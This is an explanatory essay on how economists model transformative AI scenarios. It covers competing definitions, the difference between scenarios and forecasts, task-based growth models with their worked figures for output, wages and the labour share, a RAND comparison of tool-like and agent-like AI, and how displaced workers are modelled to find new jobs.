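# Economic modelling of transformative AI scenarios and the case for funding it

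## What a transformative AI scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy would match or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Economic statistics show no such effect yet, so economists study it with models. They make assumptions about what future AI systems will be able to do, how many firms will use them and how easily displaced workers will find other jobs. Then they calculate the resulting path of output, wages and employment. A scenario consists of the assumptions and the path they imply. A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, and many scenarios include no such statement.

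### Where to set the bar

The term "transformative AI" comes from a funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016) introduced it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as the grantmaker prepared to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He wanted a term for AI that would matter enormously whether or not it resembled a human mind, and he defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this leaves a lot to judgement, so he added more concrete tests. Under one of them, AI qualifies if it can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. By 2019 some other scholars had adopted the term, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*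 (2019) records. Economists have since defined it more precisely in several ways, and the definition a modeller picks largely determines which models are useful.

One option is to define transformative AI by its effect on a growth statistic. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a bakery makes more loaves with the same bakers and ovens because it has a better schedule, its TFP has risen. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, the agenda defines AI as transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times the historical average. American TFP has grown by about 1 percent a year since the Second World War, so the threshold is around 3 to 5 percent a year. Others set it much higher. *The Economics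 of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's 2024 draft of the agenda, mentions a threshold of 30 percent annual growth in output, about ten times the average of the industrial age.

Defining transformative AI by a growth threshold suits a model that calculates the growth rate, because the modeller can check whether the result meets the threshold. The threshold is a poor starting assumption for the same model, because a modeller who assumes fast growth cannot use the model to test whether AI would cause it. The definition also leaves open what happens to jobs, since an economy in which AI made everyone far more productive and put no one out of work would meet it.

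The alternative is to count tasks. The 2024 draft also lists the investor Vinod Khosla's definition, which is AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. The draft points out that the list of tasks changes as machines take them over, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did for work in 1800. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) avoid this problem by using the limiting case, in which unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. The later paper treats that case as the last of three steps, after AI that is only a tool for people and AI that automates some but not all essential tasks.

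These definitions call for a task-based model, in which production consists of tasks that either workers or machines perform. The model's input is the share of tasks that AI can do, and its output is growth, which may be disappointing if the tasks left to humans slow the rest of production. In the limiting case, AI can do every task. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, explains why that would be a change of the same order as industrialisation. Land was the scarce input before the Industrial Revolution, but afterwards labour was, and its scarcity drove up wages. AI that can replace workers in every task would make labour reproducible, like machinery, and end its scarcity. Output could then grow about as fast as computing power accumulates, which *The Economics of p(doom)* puts at 20 to 30 percent a year on past trends. A model built to study how displaced office workers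 find other jobs would be of little use in this case, because there would be no other jobs.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, repeats an earlier description of "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The definition doesn't specify a growth rate, a share of tasks or a price. To an economist, it resembles a sudden, very large increase in the supply of brilliant researchers who can't do physical work themselves.

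A useful model here separates kinds of mental work and accounts for what the geniuses have to wait for. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish routine knowledge workers, who apply existing knowledge, from geniuses, who create new knowledge. In their model, firms underuse geniuses in the short run because managers have designed most workflows to avoid hard problems. Benjamin Jones studied research and development and found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption slow progress.

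The same future can meet one definition and not another. In the most extreme of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), American output is growing by 15 percent a year in 2030, and AI performs 30 percent of the economy's work. This scenario probably meets the TFP threshold, but its growth rate is half the 30 percent growth threshold, and it is far from full automation.

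### Scenario, forecast and no-AI path

Karnofsky's essay contains a forecast as well as definitions. He put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036, at 10 percent or more. That is a claim about the world, so new evidence can raise or lower the probability. On Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters, the median date for a general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by late 2024, according to the draft agenda.

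A scenario is a conditional statement, such as "if AI can do this many tasks and firms adopt it at this rate, then output and wages will take this path". Korinek, Jones and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". An online version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, lets visitors enter their own expectations about AI and see the economy they imply. Entering different expectations changes the path, but doesn't make or withdraw a prediction.

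A scenario's assumptions can therefore turn out false while its reasoning is sound, or the reverse. If AI progress stalls next year, the extreme scenario will not happen, but the reasoning from its assumptions to its path may still be sound. The reasoning is wrong if AI spreads as assumed and output follows a quite different path. This separation is convenient for modellers but also a weakness, since they can nearly always say that the assumptions were not met.

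A scenario's effects are measured against a no-AI path, the course the modelled economy would have taken without AI. An economy that produces 100 units in 2026 and grows by 2 percent a year without AI, the rate Korinek and colleagues assume for the United States, would produce 108.2 units in 2030. If output in 2030 is instead 8.3 percent above the no-AI path, as in their middle scenario, the economy produces about 117.2 units, and growth has averaged roughly 4 percent a year. The 8.3 percent is the gap between the two paths in 2030, not the annual growth rate or the total growth since 2026.

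The distinction matters most with bad news. In the same model, wages grow by 1.67 percent a year without AI. A group of workers whose pay ends up 3 percent below the no-AI path after four years would therefore still earn about 3.6 percent more than at the start. Headline writers can easily mistake this shortfall for a pay cut.

Nobody will ever observe the no-AI path. Output statistics for 2030 will include the effects of AI, so any estimate of the gap will depend on an assumption about how the economy would have grown without it. This makes a scenario much harder to check after the fact. It matters little for comparing scenarios, because they all share the same baseline. If baseline growth is 1.5 percent instead of 2, both paths in the example end lower and the gap can stay at 8.3 percent.

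Scenarios are useful partly because economists' forecasts are hard to compare. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews estimates ranging upwards from the modest near-term gains projected by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and attributes the differences to assumptions about how many tasks AI covers, how fast it spreads and whether it speeds up innovation. With scenarios, economists can vary these assumptions one at a time in a single model. Korinek's 2024 summary adds that policymakers can test institutions against several futures and look for measures that work tolerably well in all of them.

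In practice, scenarios and forecasts are slightly harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Korinek, Jones and colleagues chose their three scenarios to correspond broadly to the range of published predictions, so forecasts influenced what they modelled. Readers will also be tempted to treat the middle scenario as the best guess. But Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose economists did the work, does not say which future is more likely. One of those economists, Peter McCrory, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

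### The quantities the models track

Output in these models usually means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, mostly those that are sold. GDP includes a haircut at a barber's but not a free one at home. It also misses much of what people do with AI at home.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the United States it is about 60 percent, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. The labour share can fall without workers getting poorer. Suppose a bakery earns 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If new machines double its income to 200 and wages rise to 90, the workers earn 50 percent more, but their share falls to 45 percent.

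The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a spare left shoe is no use to someone who lacks a right one. Two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity. Most tasks at work are closer to the shoes. A restaurant that learns to cook ten times faster can still serve only as many guests as it has clean plates for. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, which means that when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce task limits total output. Estimates range from below one to above one, and much of the disagreement about growth comes from disagreement about this number.

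Automation means that AI does a task outright, and augmentation means that it makes the worker who does the task more productive. Software that produces a finished translation of a washing-machine manual automates the task, while software that produces a draft for a translator to correct augments the translator. If both save the same amount per page, the gain in TFP in the model of Korinek and colleagues is also the same, to a first approximation, but under automation the translator's fee goes to the software's owner.

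### How the subject formed

Economists were modelling automation long before large language models. Korinek and colleagues take the formal structure of their tasks from a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones tied this approach to AI and long-run growth in a 2019 volume. They let machines take over tasks in producing ideas as well as goods, and showed that the effect on growth depends on how well tasks substitute for one another, on bottlenecks and on how ideas are produced. Under some assumptions, their equations produce a singularity, in which growth speeds up until output becomes infinite in finite time.

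That volume grew out of a 2017 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, and dealt mostly with narrow systems that are good at one kind of prediction. But the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told the economists that the brain is a computer made of meat and that "there is no magic there", so he saw little that computers would not eventually do.

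The move to transformative AI as a subject of its own came later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal drew on a workshop at Asilomar in March 2024, circulated a draft agenda that autumn and published it as an NBER working paper in September 2025. It names nine "Grand Challenges":

- economic growth
- invention, discovery and innovation
- income distribution
- concentration of decision-making and power
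- geoeconomics, the use of economic strength against other states
- information, communication and knowledge
- AI safety and alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions
- meaning and well-being
- transition dynamics

Some of the questions under each heading suit a model well, such as what the main bottlenecks for growth will be and how the costs of safety compare with its economic benefits. Others, such as what economics can contribute to the meaning of life without work, are harder to put into equations. Coverage so far is uneven. The model of Korinek and colleagues covers growth, innovation, distribution and the transition, but leaves out catastrophic risk and politics.

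The same three economists organised an NBER conference at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025, supported by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft (NBER, *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025*). The University of Chicago Press published its sixteen studies as a book, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026). *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, reprints Brynjolfsson's opening charge, which asked participants to "suspend disbelief". He asked them to take something like Amodei's country of geniuses as given and think through what it would mean for their own fields, from taxation to the organisation of firms. The editors justify this by calling transformative AI a "non-zero probability scenario" with consequences large enough to deserve rigorous analysis.

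The book's sixteen papers are not evidence that transformative AI is coming, because the organisers asked contributors to assume it. The papers can show what would follow if it came, and where economists who accept that assumption still disagree.

Interest has since spread beyond people who expect a transformation. Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter urging policymakers to prioritize research on AI's economic effects. Acemoglu signed it, although his estimates of those effects are among the lowest.

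Whether such research deserves support depends on the answers to three questions. How do the models convert an assumption about AI into a figure for output, wages or risk? Can anybody trust that figure when the event it describes has not happened? Is the work worth paying for if the scenario may never happen?

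## How models turn AI capabilities into output and income

Task-based models use measurements of individual tasks, such as how much time AI saves a lawyer on a contract review, to estimate effects that economists can't yet measure, such as how much AI will add to American output in 2030. The modeller first works out how much cheaper AI makes each task and adds up the savings. The next step, working out how firms, workers and investors respond to the new costs, is harder. The model that Korinek and colleagues built for their three scenarios covers both steps, and its main results can be calculated with little more than multiplication.

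### Tasks, instances and five inputs

In this model, a task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is a single performance of it, such as reviewing one lease. This distinction lets the model represent the gradual spread of AI, with some firms using it to review leases while others still review them by hand.

Either a worker or capital performs each instance, and firms pick whichever is cheaper. Capital means everything from lorries to the computers that run AI. Firms rent it at a going rate, much as they pay workers a going wage. Suppose a review costs $100 in a lawyer's time and software can do it for $64. The firm uses the software, and competition brings the price of a review down to $64.

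Five inputs describe AI in a scenario:

- *m* is the share of tasks that AI affects. Tasks count by pay, so one that accounts for 1 percent of the country's wage bill makes up 1 percent of *m*.
- *d* is the share of those tasks' instances that firms actually do with AI.
- *a* is the productivity gain per instance, in logarithms. A gain of 0.45 means 1.57 times as much output for the same cost, which is how a $100 review comes to cost $64.
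- The automation share is the fraction of AI's instances that it automates rather than augments.
- The reinstatement ratio is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI automates.

The first two inputs follow S-shaped curves. In every scenario they start at 0.14 and 0.10 in mid-2026, values taken from data on AI use, and the scenarios diverge after that. The gain per instance stays flat or rises linearly. The scenarios cap the share of tasks AI can affect at 62.4 percent, the employment share of the office, sales, professional and management jobs that Korinek and colleagues call cognitive. This excludes physical work. In the online version, Anthropic gives the example that AI can draft a nurse's discharge instructions or order supplies for her ward but can't bathe a patient.

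### From cheaper tasks to a more productive economy

Economists add up the savings using Hulten's theorem, from 1978. If one part of an efficient economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the percentage saving times that part's share of total spending. If haircuts make up 1 percent of spending and hairdressers find a way to work 10 percent more cheaply, the economy becomes 0.1 percent more productive. Economists don't need to know what the hairdressers do with the time they save, because workers and machines in an efficient economy are already where they are most useful, and moving a few of them adds almost nothing to the direct saving.

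For AI, the sum over all tasks comes to:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × *m* × *d* × *a*

The labour share appears because *m* is a share of workers' pay, and pay is only 60 percent of income. In the "substantial" scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks by the start of 2030, firms use it on 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, and the gain per instance is 0.45. The result is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, so total factor productivity is about 3 percent higher than it would be without AI.

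That gain equals about three years of normal TFP growth, though it may seem small for a technology that does 12 percent of the country's work and makes that work 57 percent more productive. The formula leaves out the automation share because automation and augmentation raise TFP equally if they save the same amount.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if the price of a review falls from $100 to $64, firms buy about 25 percent more reviews but spend a fifth less on them. Any further saving then applies to a smaller part of the economy. This makes little difference in the substantial scenario, where the formula gives a gain of 0.032 and the exact gain is 0.029. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.144, compared with roughly 0.122 from the full equations.

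The gap between the simple formula and the full equations keeps widening as the gain per instance grows. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work. If it did that work at no cost, the simple formula would give an infinite gain, but the full equations give a rise in TFP of about 49 percent, because people would still need the other 70 percent of the work and it would cost as much as before.

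The theorem also depends on competition. A company with a monopoly on legal AI could charge $99 for a review that costs it $64. Most of the saving would then become profit, and firms would use the software on fewer leases than they should.

### The same formula with other numbers

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect comes from the same calculation. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) combined Hulten's theorem with the evidence then available. In the symbols above, *m* is 0.199, from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could speed up. The equivalent of *d* is 0.23, the share of those tasks that would be worth automating. The saving in labour costs is about 27 percent, from early trials of AI at work, and the labour share is 0.57. The product is 0.57 × 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent over ten years.

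Acemoglu then cut the figure further because the early trials covered tasks that are easy to learn. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate as a productivity gain of roughly 0.05 percent a year and GDP 1.1 to 1.6 percent higher after a decade.

The "modest" scenario of Korinek and colleagues gives almost the same gain as Acemoglu's estimate (0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.007), but reaches it by 2030, in about half the time. Their extreme scenario gives a gain about 20 times as large as Acemoglu's, because AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, firms use it on 2.6 times as large a share of them, and each gain is about three times as big. Since these inputs are multiplied together, a reader who thinks Acemoglu was somewhat too cautious about each one can end up predicting a much larger total gain.

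Economists can disagree about an input even when they take it from the same study. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, follows Acemoglu's method but finds that AI could affect 40 percent of GDP instead of 20. Both figures come from the 2023 exposure study, which sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do and scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu wanted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he left out those scored 0.5, which he read as "AI can do half of this task". But AI could do 50 to 90 percent of each task in that group. Arnon includes these tasks with a weight of 0.7. For tasks that AI could do 90 to 99 percent of, he uses a weight of 0.95 instead of Acemoglu's 0.75.

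This looks like a real correction, and it doubles the estimate without any new information about AI. Arnon keeps the assumption that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating, and assumes that labour-cost savings rise from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. Arnon projects that TFP and GDP will both be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades, because firms run out of tasks worth automating.

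*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers in which each year of progress in the best models cut task time by 8 percent. Projecting this forward gives a productivity effect of 175.1 percent, and 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 comes to 19.9 percent over ten years, about 28 times Acemoglu's figure.

Much of that gap comes from the calculation rather than the experiments. A cost can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the 175 percent effect can't be a cost saving. If it means that a worker produces 2.75 times as much, the cost of the task falls by 64 percent. The log gain is then 1.01, and the total drops to about 11.5 percent. The calculation also leaves out the fact that some tasks aren't worth automating. Applying Acemoglu's 23 percent for the share that are lowers the total to 2.6 percent, a little under four times his estimate.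 Better AI explains the remaining difference.

So most of the dispute is about numbers that people can measure, but the formula covers only the tasks on today's list. Arnon says his projections leave out new products, new kinds of work and AI's effect on innovation. A better estimate of *m* won't convince someone who expects most of the benefit to come from these.

### Why output rises by more than productivity

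In the substantial scenario, TFP ends up 3.1 percent above the no-AI path and GDP 8.3 percent above. Most of the difference comes from new machines.

When software takes over a contract review, the firm rents $64 worth of computing instead of paying a lawyer $100. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over 9 percent of all work in this way, and firms would use 18 percent more capital than without AI if the rental rate stayed the same. Investors don't supply that much at the old rate, so the rate rises and the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger.

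Capital earns a little over 40 percent of income in this scenario, so 13.8 percent more capital adds about 5.5 percent to output. Productivity adds 3.1 percent. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a percent, and the total gain is 8.3 percent. Faster research has only a very small effect in the model before 2030.

The table gives the inputs of Korinek and colleagues and their results at the start of 2030.

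| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects (*m*) | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI (*d*) | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Log gain per instance (*a*) | – | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
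| Capital stock, above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP, above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Net return to capital, per year | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

At 2025 prices, GDP in 2030 is $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. Even in the substantial scenario, the economy grows 5.4 percent, faster than the 4.7 percent the American economy grew in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom.

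Nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027. The gain depends on the product *m* × *d* × *a*, and in the extreme scenario all three terms rise at once, so the product grows almost fortyfold between mid-2026 and 2030. This makes the scenarios hard to check early, since a country on its way to 15 percent growth would look quite ordinary for the first year or so. Growth reaches 15.4 percent only at the end of the period, after accelerating steeply. Anthropic points out that an economy growing at this rate doubles every 4.5 years, but the model stops in 2030, and by then AI already does almost half of all cognitive work.

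The capital figures in the extreme scenario are a good reason to doubt it. Without AI, the capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so an extra 56.3 percent is worth nearly two years of GDP. Investors would have to fund this by 2030, on top of what they would have invested anyway. Foreign savers could supply some of the money, but it would still be an enormous amount to build in less than four years.

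### How the gain divides between workers and owners

If software reviews a contract for $64 instead of the $100 a lawyer would be paid, the economy saves $36, but the wage bill falls by the full $100. If the software cost $95, the economy would save only $5, and the wage bill would still fall by $100. The labour share can therefore fall a long way while productivity hardly rises.

In the substantial scenario, automation reduces labour's share by about 6.8 percent, after allowing for workers' new tasks. Workers regain about 2 percent because spending shifts towards the things only they can do, which have become expensive compared with what AI does. They lose about another 1.5 percent because machines also become scarcer, which shifts spending towards them too. The net fall is a little over 6 percent, from 60 percent of income to roughly 56. Korinek and colleagues note that this is slightly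 less than the entire decline in the American labour share in the four decades after 1980.

The 60 percent starting point is a conventional value. Axios reports that the actual share fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though published measures differ in what they count. Using 53 percent in the TFP formula would lower the gain in the substantial scenario from 3.2 to 2.9 percent.

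A smaller share of a bigger economy can still be a raise. What happens to the average wage depends on the rental rate of capital, through an accounting rule that holds approximately in any competitive economy of this kind:

0.6 × wage gain + 0.4 × rise in the rental rate ≈ TFP gain

All the income from production goes to either workers or owners of capital, so together they receive the whole productivity gain. If the rental rate didn't change, workers would get all of it, and wages in the substantial scenario would rise by about 5.5 percent, even though AI had taken over 9 percent of the work. Owners would earn more in total because they owned more machines, but they would earn the same amount per machine as before. In the scenario itself, however, the rental rate rises by about 4.6 percent, which absorbs more than half of the gain, so wages rise by only about 2 percent.

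Workers therefore stand to gain a lot from machines being plentiful. In the model, how plentiful machines become depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1 percent rise in the rental rate. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 and reran the extreme scenario with other values. The next table shows the results, scaled so that GDP without AI is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40.

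| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP | Workers' income | Owners' income | Net return to capital | Average wage against the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 50 | 71 | 10.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 | 132 | 60 | 73 | 8.3% | +9.7% |
| 6 | 137 | 64 | 73 | 7.5% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | 143 | 70 | 73 | 6.5% | +30.1% |

Owners' total income is almost the same in every row. It comes from a few expensive machines at the top of the table and from many cheap ones at the bottom, where owners must save far more to buy them. Nearly all the extra output from more plentiful capital goes to workers. With an elasticity of 3, workers' total earnings are the same as they would have been without AI, because a higher average wage offsets the fall in employment.

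All four rows assume the same AI, but the average wage ranges from 9.2 percent below the no-AI path to 30.1 percent above it. That range is much larger than the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios at the standard setting. The setting that varies across the rows may be the most important number in the model for determining who gains, and Korinek and colleagues admit that they haven't measured it.

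The elasticity of 3 used by Korinek and colleagues is a compromise. A study by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo implies an elasticity of about 6 for the very long run, after decades of saving, which the three considered on the high side. Five years of saving at historical rates would imply less than 3, but Korinek and colleagues chose a higher value because so much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance anywhere in the world and install within a year or two.

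That is reasonable for chips as long as there is electricity to run them. But one estimate puts the power needs of the world's AI data centres at 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level, and power stations take longer to build than data centres. The model also leaves out a link between growth and saving. People who expect to be much richer in five years have less reason to save today, so they would want a higher return before lending money for a data centre. Korinek and colleagues say that adding this link could raise the return to capital substantially. Both considerations point towards the upper rows of the table.

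Wages are most at risk when AI is only slightly better than the people it replaces. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, as with self-service checkouts. The model's approximate formula puts the average wage in the substantial scenario below the no-AI path if the elasticity of capital supply is less than about 1.3. If the gain per instance were 0.10 instead of 0.45, all else equal, the threshold would be about 8.6, which is higher than even the long-run evidence supports. AI would then need a lot of capital and create very little new income to pay for it.

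In one example, Korinek and colleagues keep AI's reach, use and gain per instance from the substantial scenario. They assume that 90 percent of AI's work is automated, no new human tasks appear, new jobs are harder to find and the elasticity is 1. GDP ends up 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is rapid progress in robotics. Without it, AI can affect physical work only indirectly, and this omission is the main reason the scenarios end in 2030. Capable robots would remove the bottleneck that holds back output and would compete with the electricians and carers who do well in these scenarios.

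The model also has no recessions, because it assumes there is always enough demand for everything the economy can produce. In reality, if a bank lays off an analyst and she cancels her new kitchen, the carpenter loses work too, so the model's unemployment figures are probably too low. The model leaves out the boom in data centre construction, which adds to demand, and financial crises, which a heavily indebted building programme could well cause.

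The model assumes that no AI system causes a catastrophe and that nobody taxes capital, retrains workers or blocks data centres. The 45 percent labour share in the extreme scenario therefore excludes any government response, although it's hard to imagine a government not responding.

The model also simplifies capital by including only one kind, so servers and warehouses are interchangeable. Machines in the model don't get better at the tasks they were already doing in 2024. Letting them improve would raise growth, and Korinek and colleagues think it could also support the labour share, because work that only people can do would become relatively more valuable.

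The model includes a rise in the return to capital, which strongly affects who gains, partly because several economists who read a draft pointed out that AI could cause it. On other matters, the economists disagreed with the authors and with one another. Anthropic reports that some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one thought that AI could speed up technological progress by more than the model allows.

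### When AI can replace any worker

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, models what happens when physical work is not a bottleneck. It compares two extreme versions of the economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can add more of it by buying computers.

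There are no tasks in this model. Output depends on capital and on labour, with technology making labour more productive:

output = capital^0.35 × (technology × labour)^0.65

In Tool World, labour consists of people, and AI raises output only by helping researchers improve technology. In Agent World, labour consists of people plus AI agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people. The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware. This creates a loop in which more output pays for more hardware, which runs more agents, which produce more output. Hardware also becomes 15 percent cheaper every year until it costs 1 percent of its 2025 price.

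Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Growth averages 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. By 2045 the Agent World economy is on average 3.55 times as large as the Tool World one.

The average of 3.55 times is high because output explodes in a few runs, sometimes to several orders of magnitude above Tool World's. An economy that grows by 5.8 percent a year for twenty years ends up only about twice as large as one that grows by 2.0 percent. In the median run, Agent World grows by 4.6 percent a year, which would make it about two-thirds larger than Tool World after twenty years. In 2 percent of runs, it grows more slowly than Tool World.

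The size of the gap depends mostly on two inputs, the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run and the share of GDP spent on hardware. The range for the number of agents per unit runs from 0.00001 to 0.01, a factor of a thousand, and Sytsma classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence behind it. The average growth rate therefore depends heavily on the endpoints of that range. The model does show the direction of the effect, though Sytsma calls even that unsurprising, since only Agent World can keep outgrowing its human population.

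The main theoretical difference between Agent World and the model of Korinek and colleagues is how well AI replaces people. In the Korinek model, human and AI work complement each other, so the tasks AI can't do limit what the rest can produce. In Agent World, an AI agent is a perfect substitute for a person in every job, so no task imposes this limit. Sytsma accepts that growth would be much lower if human and AI work were complements, as studies of current AI suggest they are.

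Agent World also assumes that AI is safe and that workers move to other activities without friction. Given these assumptions, Sytsma calculates that safety, or any other advantage outside the model, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP before a government should prefer Tool World. The lower figure is for a very cautious government, which gives little weight to the few runs with spectacular growth. Sytsma considers this a low threshold if Agent World carries a risk of human extinction. But the calculation ends in 2045, and if the difference in growth lasted, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

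The model is of little use for predicting how workers would fare. In this kind of equation, capital receives 35 percent of income and labour 65 percent, whatever happens to technology. But in Agent World "labour" includes the agents, whose earnings go to their owners. If agents did nine times as much work as people, and pay were proportional to output, the official labour share would stay at 65 percent, but human workers would receive only a tenth of that, or 6.5 percent of the country's income.

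## How models treat displaced workers and wages

A model that calculates only output and income has no unemployment. The wage adjusts until firms want exactly as many workers as there are, and a clerk replaced by software immediately starts a different job at the same wage as everyone else. AI affects employment only by changing how many people work in each occupation. With the inputs of Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, about 5 percent of cognitive workers would move to other occupations by 2030, compared with about 23 percent in the extreme scenario.

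All the extra unemployment in the model comes from obstacles to workers moving from cognitive occupations to other ones. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of workers, and the rest include cooks, care assistants and electricians. AI takes over tasks only in the cognitive group. The other group gains jobs because a richer economy wants more of everything, including the meals and wiring that AI can't supply. But pay in cognitive occupations falls too slowly to save the jobs there, and people who lose them need time to find work, especially in an unfamiliar occupation.

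### From one job to the next

In the extreme scenario, for example, AI can process an insurance clerk's claims by 2029 for about half of what her time costs. Her employer would keep her on if her pay fell far enough, but each year in the model, the cognitive wage moves only halfway to the level at which everyone would have a job. In the meantime, the insurer wants fewer clerks than it has. It stops replacing people who leave, and when that isn't enough, it lays off the rest of the surplus, including her.

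Layoffs may be rarer in the milder scenarios than one would expect. About 7 percent of the model's cognitive workers quit in a normal year, while cognitive employment in the substantial scenario falls by only 3.9 percent over three and a half years. Firms could make most of that reduction by not replacing workers who quit, although people also quit less when jobs are scarce. The typical person harmed would then be someone who left a job for ordinary reasons and finds that few firms are hiring.

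The clerk can look for work in both groups of occupations. In each group, a matching function gives the number of people hired in a month:

hires = 0.76 × S × V / (S^1.27 + V^1.27)^(1/1.27)

Here V is the number of job openings and S is the amount of searching. Hires rise with both but can't exceed either. Even with unlimited openings, only 76 percent of searchers find a job within the month.

The model counts the clerk's search for another cognitive job in full, but in normal times it counts her search outside cognitive work at only 17 percent, because she can't quickly become an electrician. In the model's economy without AI, this gives her about an 18 percent chance each month of finding a new cognitive job and a 4 percent chance of finding one elsewhere.

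The 17 percent comes from American survey data for 2010 to 2019. Among unemployed people who found a job, 19 percent of former cognitive workers left cognitive work, and 11 percent of other workers entered it. The odds of changing group were 19 to 81, or 0.23, for former cognitive workers and 11 to 89, or 0.12, for the others. If jobs are easier to get in one group, one of these odds rises and the other falls by the same factor, so multiplying them cancels the effect. The square root of 0.23 × 0.12 is 0.17.

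Korinek and colleagues lower this figure to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one. Some evidence supports 0.08. Among job-finders, 10 percent of managers and professionals leave cognitive work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office staff, and a figure fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. The 0.04 is a guess about what happens when a great many people search at once for jobs that employers haven't created yet.

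The guess matters a lot. The matching function caps hiring at 76 percent of search effort, so a figure of 0.04 caps the clerk's chance of finding a job outside cognitive work at about 3 percent a month, however many electricians the country needs. If she could get only those jobs, she would have a 50 percent chance of still searching after almost two years. The median American adult was more optimistic in a survey that Korinek and colleagues ran in August 2026, expecting a worker displaced by AI to need about eight months, which corresponds to a figure of 0.06.

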